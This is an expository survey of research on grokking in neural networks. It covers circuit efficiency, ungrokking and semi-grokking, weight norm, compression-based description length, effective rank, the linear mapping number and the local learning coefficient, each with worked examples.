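The loss curves show that solutions that generalise have moderate norms, but they do not explain why a memorised table should need larger weights than an algorithm. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) offers a reason by comparing the efficiency of circuits, which are parts of a network that each map inputs to logits. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits with a small norm. Nanda and colleagues had speculated about a similar explanation, and Varma and colleagues turned the idea into testable predictions.

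Their argument begins with a network that already answers every training pair correctly. Its loss on one pair is

log(1 + Σ exp(wrong logit − correct logit)),

where the sum runs over all the wrong answers. Every difference in the sum is negative, so multiplying all the logits by a number greater than 1 lowers the loss. For example, with 113 possible answers, a correct logit of 10 and all others at 0, the loss is about 0.005. Raising the correct logit to 20 reduces it to about 0.0000002. Training therefore keeps increasing the logits after accuracy reaches 100%, and this usually requires larger weights.

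Weight decay has the opposite effect. Varma and colleagues represent it as a second term in the loss:

total loss = training loss + (α/2) × norm²,

where α sets its strength. Suppose the network contains a table and a mechanism that produce the same logits on the training pairs. Strengthening the mechanism and weakening the table by the same amount leaves the training loss unchanged. If the mechanism is more efficient, the exchange reduces the norm, and so the total loss falls. Gradient descent therefore continues the exchange while every training answer stays correct. Test accuracy rises once the mechanism's logits outweigh the table's on unseen pairs.

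How completely the more efficient circuit replaces the other depends on how the norm grows with the logits. Let P be the norm a circuit needs to produce logits of a standard size. Suppose that multiplying those logits by w multiplies the norm by w^(1/κ), as in a ReLU network with κ layers and no bias terms. The squared norm is then w^(2/κ)P². If κ is 2 or more, each further increase in the logits adds no more squared norm than the last, and the circuit with the smallest P ends up producing all of the logits. If κ is less than 2, each increase adds more squared norm than the last, so both circuits remain, each with w proportional to its own P^(−2κ/(2−κ)).

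### A simulation with two circuits

According to Varma and colleagues, three conditions together are enough for grokking:

1. The network can fit its training data with a mechanism that generalises or a table that does not.
2. The mechanism is more efficient than the table.
3. The network learns the mechanism more slowly.

They showed this in a simulation with two fixed circuits. One gave the right answer to every input, while the other was right on the training inputs but confidently wrong on the test inputs. Gradient descent could change only how strongly each circuit contributed to the logits.

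The researchers controlled how fast each circuit learned by making its strength the product of two numbers. The first started at zero and grew at a rate proportional to the second, so a small second number made the circuit learn slowly at first. They then removed the second and third conditions in turn.

| Simulation | Norm for standard logits: mechanism, table | Starting value of second number: mechanism, table | Result |
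|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions | 1, 2 | 0.005, 1 | Mechanism grows noticeably by step 2,500 and displaces the table; test loss falls late and the norm falls |
| Less efficient mechanism | 4, 2 | 0.005, 1 | Mechanism never grows; test loss stays high |
| Equal learning speeds | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | Training and test loss fall together, with no grokking |

The simulation used κ = 1.2, for which the formula above gives w proportional to P^−3. The table needs twice the norm that the mechanism does, so the mechanism should end up eight times as strong as the table, which shrinks but does not disappear.

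This shows that the three conditions can produce grokking, but the researchers built them in by hand, so it does not show that real networks meet them. Varma and colleagues cite Nanda and colleagues' work as evidence for a mechanism that forms slowly, but they do not know why it does. Later work has used the difference in speed to predict where grokking occurs. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) put one edge of the grokking region at about p = 168, but five runs grokked beyond it, at p = 173, 181 and 191.

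### The critical dataset size

Varma and colleagues explain the difference in efficiency by considering what happens when the training set gains one example. The efficiency of the best network can only stay the same or fall, because a more efficient network for the larger set would also have been a better solution for the smaller one.

A memorised table almost never gets a new training example right already, so it needs extra weight norm to store the answer. The norm it needs for given logits therefore grows with the training set. A mechanism already gets the new example right, so its weights can stay as they are and the norm it needs stays constant.

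With a handful of examples, the table should need a smaller weight norm than the mechanism. The table's norm grows as examples are added, until it equals the mechanism's. Varma and colleagues call the number of examples at this point the **critical dataset size**. Weight decay favours the table when the dataset is well below this size and the mechanism when it is well above, in which case the network should grok. If a task has few possible inputs, even the full set may be too small for the mechanism to have the smaller norm.

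The critical size should not depend on the strength of weight decay. Stronger decay raises the norm penalty on both circuits in the same proportion, so it doesn't change which penalty is smaller, though it can change how quickly one circuit replaces the other.

The same reasoning may explain why, under weight decay, the networks of Doshi and colleagues stopped reproducing the wrong answers in their training data. Storing each wrong answer takes extra norm, and with enough weight decay, removing that norm evidently reduces the penalty by more than it raises the training loss.

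### Measuring efficiency

Varma and colleagues measured the efficiency of tables and mechanisms separately by training networks that should contain only one or the other. To get tables, they replaced all the training answers with random ones, which no rule can produce. To get mechanisms, they trained on large parts of the addition table mod 113 and kept networks in which the cosine waves of the rotation method made up more than 95% of the logits. They varied the weight decay, random seed and training set size, then compared networks with similar logits.

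The results matched the prediction. For a given logit size, networks trained on random answers needed a larger norm when they had more examples to store, while networks with the mechanism needed about the same norm regardless of the size of the training set.

Efficiency varied a lot between seeds, however, and the most efficient tables were more efficient than some of the mechanisms. Varma and colleagues suggest that mechanisms with different key frequencies differ in efficiency. Random answers probably also make tables look somewhat less efficient than they are. A table for real addition can store a + b and b + a together, but random answers to the two pairs usually differ.

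### Ungrokking

The theory also predicts that a network can lose an algorithm it has already learned. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the whole addition table, then continued training on a small part of it. If that part is below the critical size, memorising it requires a smaller weight norm than the algorithm does, so the network should return to memorising. They call this **ungrokking**.

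As predicted, test accuracy fell to almost zero below a certain number of training examples, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. The drop was sharp and came at nearly the same dataset size for every weight decay tested. In most of the nine other tasks tested, the threshold also did not depend on weight decay.

The researchers only removed examples, and the networks replaced the mechanism even though it still gave the correct answer for every example that remained. This differs from the forgetting of old skills that often happens when networks learn new material.

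Ungrokking is strong evidence that training does not always move from tables to rules. Which solution weight decay favours depends on the data, and for small training sets it is the table. This makes sense if the weight norm a table needs grows with its length. The smallest set in these experiments had 390 pairs, whose answers take up only about 2,700 bits. Ungrokking also means that a fall in norm is not by itself a sign of generalisation. If a network kept its logits the same size while ungrokking, its norm would fall as its test accuracy collapsed.

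### Semi-grokking

Near the critical size, the table and the mechanism are about equally efficient, so a network might keep both and answer only some of the unseen pairs correctly. Varma and colleagues call a late rise to middling accuracy **semi-grokking**. Their theory allows semi-grokking but does not require it, because the network could also end up relying on only one of the two.

The experiment used 200 networks, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. At least 6 clearly semi-grokked, including one that finished with 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully.

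In one run with 1,532 examples, which the researchers chose as an illustration, test accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. The weight norm then dropped suddenly and test accuracy rose to 100%. The researchers suspect that the network had found a more efficient version of the mechanism. If so, the norm fell both because the table shrank and because one mechanism replaced another.

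Semi-grokking is weaker evidence for the theory than ungrokking. Only six of 200 networks showed semi-grokking, and Varma and colleagues expect that many of those six would have generalised fully with more training. The mixture of circuits also doesn't fit their simple model well. If κ is the number of layers, κ should be above 2 for these transformers, and the more efficient circuit should take over completely.

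The two experiments also give different critical sizes. Networks trained from scratch on about 2,000 examples could end up at 70% test accuracy, while networks that had first learned the full table reached the same accuracy with 800 to 1,000. If efficiency alone decided the outcome, the starting point would not matter. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical size is an oversimplification, because the initial weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

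The critical size also differs from the smallest training set that produces grokking in a reasonable time. In *Omnigrok*, transformers learning addition mod 113 needed about a quarter of the table, or 3,200 pairs. Varma and colleagues put the critical size below 1,500, but their networks took millions of epochs to generalise near it.

### When the norm starts to fall

The norm usually starts to fall well before test accuracy rises, as it did in the main run of Nanda and colleagues. In a run that Varma and colleagues chose at random, the norm peaked by step 200, when the network already answered every training pair correctly. Test loss began to fall only at step 3,500. Tan and Huang (2023), in *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*, found the same order on modular addition and handwritten digits. Because the norm falls first, its fall could be a cause of the later rise in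 test accuracy.

Between steps 200 and 1,500, the norm fell while the estimated logits of both the table and the mechanism rose, so the early fall was not simply an exchange of one circuit for the other. Varma and colleagues suggest that the network was shedding weights that neither circuit needed. Their estimates tend to attribute some of the table's contribution to the mechanism, so the exact balance between the two is uncertain.

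Tan and Huang go further and call the fall in norm a sufficient but not a necessary condition for grokking. They prove that if a network fits its training data exactly, a smaller norm lets it correctly classify test inputs farther from their nearest training example, other things equal. This is a plausible explanation of generalisation for images, where similar inputs usually have the same answer, but a much less convincing one for modular addition. If each number is a list of zeros with a single 1, any two different pairs are at least 1.41 apart, and the theorem covers distances of at most 1. The training pairs closest to a test pair share one of its numbers, so their answers always differ from the correct one. For modular addition, the observed timing, not the theorem, supports the claim that a falling norm is sufficient.

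Other experiments suggest that networks generalise once their norm falls far enough. Kataria tracked 14 runs with a clear delay between memorising and generalising, and in all of them the norm fell steadily during the delay, to a median of 42% of its earlier value. The norm at the time of memorising did not predict when a network would generalise, but networks whose norm fell faster generalised sooner. Manir and Rupa found that five networks of the same width, including transformers and perceptrons, had similar norms when they grokked, with a typical weight size of 0.022 and a standard deviation of 0.003. But they trained each network only once, and always with weight decay. A common threshold would also appear if weight decay separately lowered the norm and built the mechanism that generalises. Holding the norm at a chosen value, as *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) does,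 is a better test of cause.

Weight decay can also affect when a network generalises even if the total norm barely changes. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, trained 30 networks to judge whether two numbers are both odd or both even. During the delay between fitting the training data and generalising, the norm stayed within about 4% of its starting value. Lin and Wang briefly raised or lowered the weight decay, restored it, and recorded when the network generalised. Early in the delay, these changes had no consistent effect. Later, but while test accuracy was still at chance, larger increases made the network generalise sooner and larger decreases made it generalise later. In one run, this pattern appeared around epoch 5,000, although the network did not generalise until after epoch 9,000.

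The change in how the networks responded was unrelated to the small changes in their norm, so a network can change in an important way while its total norm stays almost constant. The norm could still be a cause, because altering the weight decay presumably altered it a little too. The efficiency account is compatible with a nearly constant total if norm moves from one circuit to another, but then the total is a poor measure of how much has moved.

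### Grokking without weight decay

Varma and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their explanation is that it relies on weight decay. Power and colleagues had already observed grokking without weight decay, so the explanation is incomplete. Varma and colleagues argue that this does not make it wrong, because gradient descent may have some other tendency that favours mechanisms, and the speed of the transition may depend on both. Grokking would then slow down as weight decay decreases but could still happen at zero.

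This reply fits the known facts, but Varma and colleagues did not test it. It also leaves open whether the other tendency has anything to do with norm. Later experiments make that question more important. Networks grokked without regularisation in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025), and in *When Data Falls Short* (2025) the norm kept rising in networks that grokked. A rising norm does not by itself contradict the idea that mechanisms are more efficient, since efficiency compares the norm with the logits, and the logits may grow faster. But the account does not explain why a network without weight decay would replace a less efficient circuit with a more efficient one.

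## Estimated description length: compressing the weights and counting linear pieces

Weight norm measures the size of the weights, not how much information they store. The number of bits needed to write down what the network has learned is a more direct measure of complexity.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The **Kolmogorov complexity** of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million 1s have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, while a random string of a million digits has high complexity because no program for it is much shorter than the string itself. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) points out that almost all strings are incompressible. There are too few short programs to print them all, and fewer than 1 string in 500 has a program at least ten bits shorter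 than itself.

The length of the shortest program that produces a string depends on the programming language, but only within limits. According to *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025), no other computable measure of description length can improve on Kolmogorov complexity by more than a fixed number of bits, however long the string. A difference of a few hundred bits matters for a very short program but hardly at all for a million-bit file. The paper also notes that a program's length is easy to measure, but that it is much less clear how to measure the complexity of the function a neural network computes.

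No algorithm can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Compression gives an upper limit on it, because a compressed file and the program that unpacks it together form a program that prints the original. If the compressor misses a pattern, the estimate is too high.

### The description length of a table and a rule

The minimum description length principle is to prefer the model with the smallest total

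L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the model H, and L(D | H) is the number needed to state the data D once the model is known. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of q, stating that answer takes another −log₂ q bits. The second term is therefore the training loss, converted to bits and added up over all the examples. The first term is much harder to obtain for a network, though a theorem links it to the local learning coefficient.

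DeMoss and colleagues trained networks on 20% of the pairs for addition mod 113, or 2,554 examples. Each answer is one of 113 numbers, so it takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits to state.

| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the answers, given the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even guessing | Almost none | 17,400 | 17,400 |
| Table of training answers | 17,400 | 0 | 17,400 |
| Short program | A few hundred | 0 | A few hundred |

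In Python, a function that adds two numbers mod 113 takes 20 characters, or 160 bits, so a few hundred bits leave room for the rest of the program. These figures assume that the training pairs are already available and only the answers are missing. A table could be about a tenth smaller if it stored a + b and b + a together.

The memorised table has the same total description length as guessing, because it only moves bits from the data to the model. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) accordingly treats memorisation as the limiting case in which there is no real compression.

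### Why a short description should generalise

A short program that fits many random examples is unlikely to have done so by luck, because there are few short programs. Long programs are so numerous that some will fit almost any set of answers. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, turn this into a bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

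true error ≤ training error + Δ √[(K ln 2 + 2 ln K + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)].

K is the length of the compressed model in bits, n is the number of training examples, and Δ is the difference between the largest and smallest possible error on one example. The factor ln 2 converts bits to natural logarithms. The bound requires independent training examples from the same distribution as the test examples, and a model encoding fixed before anyone saw the data. Grokking experiments choose pairs without repetition, so they are not quite independent, but bounds of this type still hold.

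Suppose the error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so Δ = 1, and set δ to 0.05. For the table of 17,400 bits, the bound is 1.54. No error rate can exceed 1, so this is useless. A program of 300 bits gives 0.21, which applies to all 12,769 pairs. Since the program gets the training fifth right, it could be wrong on at most 26% of the unseen pairs. (It is actually wrong on none.)

Collecting more data does not improve the table's bound, which stays at about 1.54 because the table's length grows in proportion to n, while the program's bound shrinks towards zero. Recording which pairs the table covers would add another 9,200 bits and make its bound worse.

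DeMoss and colleagues use a version of this bound without the factors Δ and ln 2. Leaving out ln 2 only loosens the bound, from 0.21 to 0.25 in the example. Leaving out Δ matters more if the error is the training loss, which has no upper limit because a network can give the correct answer a probability arbitrarily close to zero. Lotfi and colleagues cap the loss by mixing a small amount of a uniform distribution into every prediction.

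The bound guarantees few errors when a network has a short description, but a network with a long description may also make few errors. A network could therefore generalise without becoming simple, so the bound does not imply that complexity must fall during grokking.

### Compressing a network

Compressing the weights directly gives a poor estimate because traces of the random initial weights usually survive training. The compressor has to preserve this random detail even where it has no effect on the network's outputs. No general method can find and remove it, because no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary piece of information is random.

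DeMoss and colleagues avoid the problem by accepting any change to the weights that barely affects the loss. They compare this to JPEG, which shrinks image files by discarding detail people do not notice. Discarding detail before compressing is called coarse-graining. DeMoss and colleagues adapted the technique from a 2014 study by Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette, who smoothed pictures of two simulated liquids mixing and found that the size of the compressed pictures rose and then fell.

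For a given network, the procedure is as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. Keep the strongest patterns until their singular values make up a share τ of the total, and drop the rest. The share is the same for every matrix, but the number of patterns it keeps can differ.
2. Round the remaining numbers to the nearest multiple of a step size s.
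3. Measure the loss again. If it has changed by ε or more, reject this pair of settings.
4. Otherwise, compress the result with bzip2, a standard compression program, and record the file size.
5. Choose new values of τ and s in the light of the results so far, and repeat. The smallest file is the estimate.

A 128 × 512 matrix contains 65,536 numbers, and each pattern needs 128 + 512 = 640, so storing the patterns instead of the matrix saves space only if at most 102 of the possible 128 are kept. Otherwise, the procedure keeps the whole matrix and only rounds its numbers.

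The smallest files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those from bzip2 alone. Each file's size is an upper limit on the complexity of the coarse-grained network, which does nearly the same job as the original, but not on the complexity of the original weights.

### The rise and fall on four tasks

DeMoss and colleagues applied the procedure throughout training on four operations mod 113. They used one-layer transformers and 20% of the pairs for addition and multiplication, and two-layer transformers and 30% of the pairs for subtraction and division. They trained the networks without regularisation, with a weight decay of 1, or with both that weight decay and their own regulariser. Their accuracy curves are averages over six random seeds.

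All the regularised networks grokked. Their complexity rose as they memorised, peaked around the time they fitted the training data, and fell as they generalised. The unregularised networks never generalised, and their complexity generally stayed high. The evidence is clearest for addition and multiplication, because DeMoss and colleagues report that on the other two tasks the unregularised model collapsed while memorising.

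They conclude that a transition in complexity is the central mechanism driving grokking. The curves fit the claim that compressed size tracks grokking. But the networks that generalised were exactly the ones with weight decay, which might have reduced the file sizes whether or not the networks generalised. A fairer comparison would include networks with weight decay that never grok.

*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (Mehendale and Chopra, 2026) made such a comparison using effective rank, which is closely related to the first step of the compression procedure.

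### Effective rank

The **effective rank** of a matrix is the number of independent directions that contribute appreciably to it. To compute it, we divide each singular value by the sum of them all, take the entropy of the resulting values, −Σ σ ln σ, and raise e to that power. A matrix with four equal nonzero singular values has an effective rank of 4. If the only nonzero singular values are 3 and 1, they become 0.75 and 0.25, and the effective rank is 1.75.

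Effective rank does not depend on a matrix's overall scale, so doubling every weight leaves this number unchanged. Some methods that favour low rank can even increase the norm. Effective ranks from different papers are not always comparable, because some researchers square the singular values first. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) does this, which would lower 1.75 to 1.38.

DeMoss and colleagues found that effective rank fell as regularised networks generalised but stayed near its maximum in unregularised ones. Mehendale and Chopra examined the timing more closely in one-layer transformers learning addition mod 97. All 29 networks that grokked had fitted their training data by step 250, but they reached 95% test accuracy between steps 6,500 and 21,000. With this spread, one can tell whether the fall in rank follows memorising or generalising.

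In the matrix that feeds the neuron layer, effective rank fell most steeply about 900 steps after the network reached 95% test accuracy, whether that happened early or late. The correlation between the two times was 0.99. The steep fall began before the network reached 95%, but in 28 of the 29 networks it began only after test accuracy had passed 10%. The fall in rank therefore probably did not start the rise in test accuracy, though it could have helped to complete it.

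Seven more networks had weight decay and memorised without grokking. Between step 4,000 and the end of training, effective rank fell by 15–23% in these networks, compared with about 60% in those that grokked. Six of the seven had weaker weight decay, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that most of the larger fall is associated with grokking and is not an automatic result of weight decay.

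An earlier fall in effective rank does seem to be automatic. With a weight decay of 1 and a learning rate of 0.001, the initial weights shrink to 2% of their size by step 4,000. Random weights spread over all directions, so removing them reduces effective rank to about 60% of its initial value even if the network never groks. This shrinkage could well contribute to the falling file sizes that DeMoss and colleagues found, since their networks had the same settings and rounding may not remove all the random detail.

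Effective rank does not track grokking in every network. Mehendale and Chopra also trained networks with one hidden layer, using squared error as the loss, and effective rank fell only after these networks had generalised. Raising the weight decay from 0 to 0.1 reduced the fall from 15% to 0.5%, but the networks grokked at almost the same time with either setting, around step 13,000.

Researchers can also measure the effective number of directions in a network's activations, the values it computes for each input, rather than in its weights. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, found that a related entropy fell below a threshold in all ten of their transformers, on average 1,020 steps before test accuracy reached 99%. Accuracy could have begun to rise before the entropy crossed the threshold, so this does not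 clearly contradict the order in Mehendale and Chopra's results. The entropy also collapsed in simpler networks that never grokked, so its fall was not enough for generalisation.

### How far the compressed size can be trusted

The rise and fall in complexity that DeMoss and colleagues report depends heavily on how they compress the weights. With bzip2 alone, the file size stays nearly constant throughout training. Rounding the weights without removing weak patterns produces files about twice as large as the full procedure does. The rise and fall still appears in networks trained with the special regulariser, but not in those trained with weight decay alone on addition and subtraction.

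For those two tasks, the evidence from ordinary weight decay therefore depends on the low-rank step. The estimates are upper limits on complexity, so they may have fallen only because the networks became easier for this compressor to handle, without becoming less complex. Low rank is a real kind of simplicity, but the complexity curves may reflect little more than the fall in rank.

The files are also much longer than a short program. DeMoss and colleagues found that none of their networks was small enough to give a useful generalisation bound, though those trained with their regulariser came closest. For the bound above to guarantee an error rate below 1, K would have to be less than about 7,300 bits, which is under one kilobyte. The one-layer transformers have roughly 225,000 weights, which take up 7.2 million bits at 32 bits each, and bzip2 hardly reduces this. A file 40 times smaller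 would still have about 180,000 bits, ten times as many as the table of training answers takes up.

Even a network that has grokked does not seem to compress its training data by the standard of minimum description length, because listing the answers would take far less space. The network may still contain a mechanism with a short description, but the procedure measures a change in relative size and does not find that description.

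The choice of ε also affects the estimates. DeMoss and colleagues use a limit of 1 when they calculate total description length. Guessing uniformly among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73, so a network that originally fitted all its training pairs could guess on a fifth of them after coarse-graining and stay within the limit. This probably makes tables look simpler than they are, because the procedure can discard part of a table and lose only some of the answers. DeMoss and colleagues explain that, in principle, the best limit is the one that minimises the total description length.

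A network may also become easier to compress because its margins grow. The margin is the gap between the correct logit and the highest wrong one, and when it is larger, the weights can change more before any answer changes. Mehendale and Chopra saw this in their simple networks. Shortly after grokking, the number of directions needed to keep 99% of test accuracy fell from 110 to 65 out of 128, while margins more than quadrupled. But the number needed to keep the outputs within 10% of their original values stayed at about 122, so the network still used nearly all its directions.

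Measuring the loss instead of accuracy reduces this problem but does not remove it, since a network with wide margins can also tolerate larger changes before its loss rises. The stricter test, based on the outputs, gives better evidence that the transformers became simpler. Their outputs depended on 27 to 53 directions per matrix at 3,000 steps before they reached 95% test accuracy, and on 11 to 17 when they reached it. For most matrices, the number of directions was halfway through its fall at about the same time as excluded loss was halfway through its rise, when the training answers were coming to depend on the mechanism. In these networks, the number of directions tracks the takeover more closely than effective rank does.

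*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to estimate description length from the course of training alone, without compressing the weights. On two standard sets of small photographs, the estimate's correlation with the gap between training and test performance was above 0.9. But photographs have no known short rule like the one for modular addition, so this result does not establish that the estimate would detect a network changing from a memorised table to an algorithm.

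### What the regulariser can show about cause

The regulariser that DeMoss and colleagues designed combines three ways of limiting information:

- It adds a penalty to the loss that is proportional to the entropy of each matrix's singular values, and so favours low effective rank.
- It adds random noise to every weight each time the network computes its answers. Detail finer than the noise becomes useless, so the network cannot rely on it.
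- It includes ordinary weight decay.

Networks with this regulariser grokked and had the smallest compressed sizes. DeMoss and colleagues describe it as causing grokking, which is true of the combination as a whole. This does not show that low rank is the cause, because weight decay alone also produced grokking on all four tasks, and noise may help for reasons unrelated to rank. The small compressed sizes are not independent evidence either, because the regulariser lowers effective rank and removes fine detail, and the compression procedure saves space by exploiting both of these properties.

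An experiment that changes only the rank would be more informative. Mehendale and Chopra limited the rank of one matrix in a transformer from the start of training by storing it as the product of two thinner matrices. Splitting a matrix this way affects training even when its rank isn't limited, so they compared the results with those of a network whose matrix was also split but could still have full rank.

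These limits did not bring grokking forward, which they should have done if low rank caused it. A limit of 32 directions on the matrix feeding the neuron layer made almost no difference, with the networks grokking at about step 14,350 on average, compared with 14,100 for the control. Limits of 24 and 16 delayed grokking and made it less reliable, although the finished mechanism needs only about 13 directions. Limiting the embedding was worse, and 15 of 20 networks failed to grok. In the simpler networks, a penalty that lowered the effective rank of the first layer before grokking also delayed it, from step 12,700 to 16,200.

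These results are strong evidence against the idea that low rank at any stage is enough to speed up grokking. They are weaker evidence against gradual pressure towards low rank, such as the penalty DeMoss and colleagues used. A network may need more directions to find the mechanism than to run it, and DeMoss and colleagues suggest that training may need a large capacity to reach a simple solution. Testing whether their rank penalty contributes anything would require adding and removing it while keeping the noise and weight decay fixed.

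### The linear mapping number

Compression estimates the description length of the weights. Another approach is to count the linear pieces of the function they compute. A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions and applies one linear map, a fixed set of multiplications and additions, within each region. A table that treats many inputs as special cases might need more linear maps than a rule.

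Counting regions works only for networks whose neurons have sharp bends. Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023), in *Grokking as Compression*, defined the **linear mapping number** (LMN) to extend the idea to smooth neurons. It takes three steps:

1. For each pair of inputs, move from one to the other in a straight line, stopping at 21 evenly spaced points. Measure how close each output comes to changing in a straight line, using r², the square of the correlation between the output and the position on the line. Average r² over all the outputs. The result is 1 if the outputs change in perfectly straight lines.
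2. Put these averages into a square matrix with a row and a column for each input. Find its eigenvalues, take their absolute values, and divide them by their sum to get proportions q₁, q₂ and so on.
3. Compute the entropy S = −Σ q log₂ q. The linear mapping number is 2^S.

Suppose six inputs form three pairs, the network uses the same linear map for both members of a pair, and inputs from different pairs have an r² of 0. The matrix has three 2 × 2 blocks of 1s along its diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 2, 2, 2, 0, 0 and 0, so the three non-zero proportions are each one third. The entropy is log₂ 3, and the LMN is 3.

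The LMN need not be a whole number, because rarely used maps count for less. If one map covered four of the six inputs and two others covered one each, the LMN would be about 2.4. A purely linear network has an LMN of exactly 1, whatever its weight norm.

Liu and colleagues trained three-layer networks with smooth neurons and a weight decay of 0.2 on 80% of the examples for each of three tasks:

- addition mod 31
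- combining two rearrangements of four objects
- XOR on five-digit binary numbers, which compares two numbers digit by digit and gives 1 wherever they differ

On the addition task, the network had memorised its training examples by step 200 and generalised around step 7,600. It was close to linear at the start of training. After it memorised the examples, its outputs changed less smoothly between inputs than they had at the start, but they became smoother again by the time it generalised.

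On all three tasks, the LMN fell steadily between memorising and generalising, and its relation to test loss was nearly linear. The weight norm's relation to test loss was more complicated, which makes the LMN a better guide to how far these networks had progressed. But Liu and colleagues did not change the LMN directly, so the relation is weak evidence of cause.

The result also depends on which layer the measurement starts from. In the main figures, Liu and colleagues treat the output of the first hidden layer as the input and ignore everything before it. When they started from the embeddings or the second hidden layer on the addition task, the LMN levelled off soon after memorisation, with no sign of the coming change. They argue that the embeddings come too early in the computation to reveal anything, and that the second hidden layer is too close to the outputs. This is reasonable, but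 someone who does not know which layer to use could miss the fall.

For addition and rearrangements, the LMN levelled off after generalisation. On XOR, it rose again after generalisation and then fell a second time, with turning points at about 15 and 20. Liu and colleagues noticed that these are 5 × 3 and 5 × 4. For each of the five digits, a network can treat the input pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 as four separate cases, or treat 01 and 10 as the same and use only three. They suggest the network moved from three cases per digit to four, perhaps because it did not yet handle the symmetry perfectly, and then back to three.

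The numbers fit this explanation well, but Liu and colleagues did not examine the weights to confirm it. If they are right, the LMN rose because the network switched between two mechanisms that both generalise. The LMN would then reflect other changes besides the algorithm replacing the memorised table, and a rise would not necessarily mean a return to memorising.

### Linear pieces near the data

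The linear pieces of a network's function can also move without becoming fewer. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) measured **local complexity**, the density of linear pieces near an input. They surrounded each input with a small set of points and counted the neurons that were on for some of these points and off for others. Each of those neurons bends the function somewhere within the neighbourhood.

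In many networks, local complexity fell, rose and then fell again. Humayun and colleagues mapped the bends in the function computed by a network trained on 1,000 handwritten digits. During the final fall, the bends gathered around the decision boundary, where the network changes from one answer to another. The function became smoother around the training images but more intricate between the classes, so the fall in local complexity near the data does not establish that the function as a whole became simpler.

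De Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025), in *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*, regard the LMN as closely related to local complexity summed over all possible inputs. They hold that both the LMN and this sum keep falling after the network has fitted its training data. The migration of bends is consistent with that, but measurements near the data cannot confirm it. Their own transformers grokked without weight decay. In these networks, the amount of information the hidden layers revealed about the input began to fall around the time that test accuracy began to rise, so at least one compression-like change does not require weight decay.

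The final fall in local complexity often has little relation to ordinary test accuracy. In the digit network it began around step 10,000, when the network started to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes. Humayun and colleagues call this delayed robustness and found it in networks that had generalised long before. They saw the bends move in the same way while a transformer grokked modular addition, but its neurons were smooth and had no exact bends to count. Smoothness around the data is also harder to connect with the rule when neighbouring inputs have different answers.

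### An estimate from small programs

In *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) estimated the Kolmogorov complexity of the weights without a standard compressor. They sorted each layer's weights into four equal groups by size, replaced each weight with its group number, and cut the resulting grid into 4 × 4 blocks. Each distinct block has a score, which is higher the less often very small, randomly chosen computer programs would print that block. Repeating a block adds only the logarithm of the number of copies to the estimate.

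Because the four groups are always equal in size, shrinking all the weights by the same factor leaves the estimate unchanged, so weight decay cannot lower it just by making the weights smaller.

Zhang and colleagues applied this to a 48-layer transformer trained on arithmetic mod 97. The estimate stayed high and nearly flat from step 100 to step 1,000, while the network memorised. It dropped sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, as the network began to generalise, and was lowest at step 100,000, by which time bands and blocks had appeared in the weights. Unlike DeMoss and colleagues' compressed size, the estimate did not rise during memorisation, probably because it was already close to its maximum for the initial random weights.

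The fall is useful evidence because it comes from a different method and a much deeper network, but it is hard to interpret. The procedure reduces the weights to four levels without checking whether the network would still work, so it measures how regular the weights look, not how short a description of what they do could be. It also adds up all 48 layers, although the finished network could skip about sixteen of them with almost no loss of accuracy, so part of the fall may come from layers that no longer contribute to the answers.

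Zhang and colleagues also built a simplified mathematical model that switches suddenly from a dense set of weights to a sparse one. Its training rule deletes weak weights, so the drop in complexity is built in. They present the model as a hypothesis about how transformers behave, not as a result derived from how transformers learn.

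## The local learning coefficient: complexity as the volume of good weights

If small errors in a network's weights barely affect its loss, the weights don't need to be specified precisely. DeMoss and colleagues relied on this when they rounded weights before compressing them. The **local learning coefficient** (LLC) measures this tolerance for error without depending on a particular compressor. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many settings of the weights give the same outputs.

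### The volume around a solution

Take a setting of the weights, w*, whose loss is the lowest in its neighbourhood. Let V(ε) be the volume of the nearby weights whose loss is less than ε above that minimum. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC as the exponent λ in

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1),

which holds as ε shrinks towards zero. Here c is a constant and m is a whole number, usually 1 in simple cases, where the last factor disappears. A high LLC means that the volume shrinks quickly, so the good weights are a small target.

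With two weights, the volume is an area. The table shows three possible losses, each with a minimum of zero at the origin. For each loss, it gives the share of the square from −1 to 1 in both weights where the loss is below ε.

| Loss | Share at ε = 10⁻⁴ | Share at ε = 10⁻⁸ | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 0.008% | 0.0000008% | 1 |
| w₁² | 1% | 0.01% | 1/2 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 19% | 2% | 1/4 |

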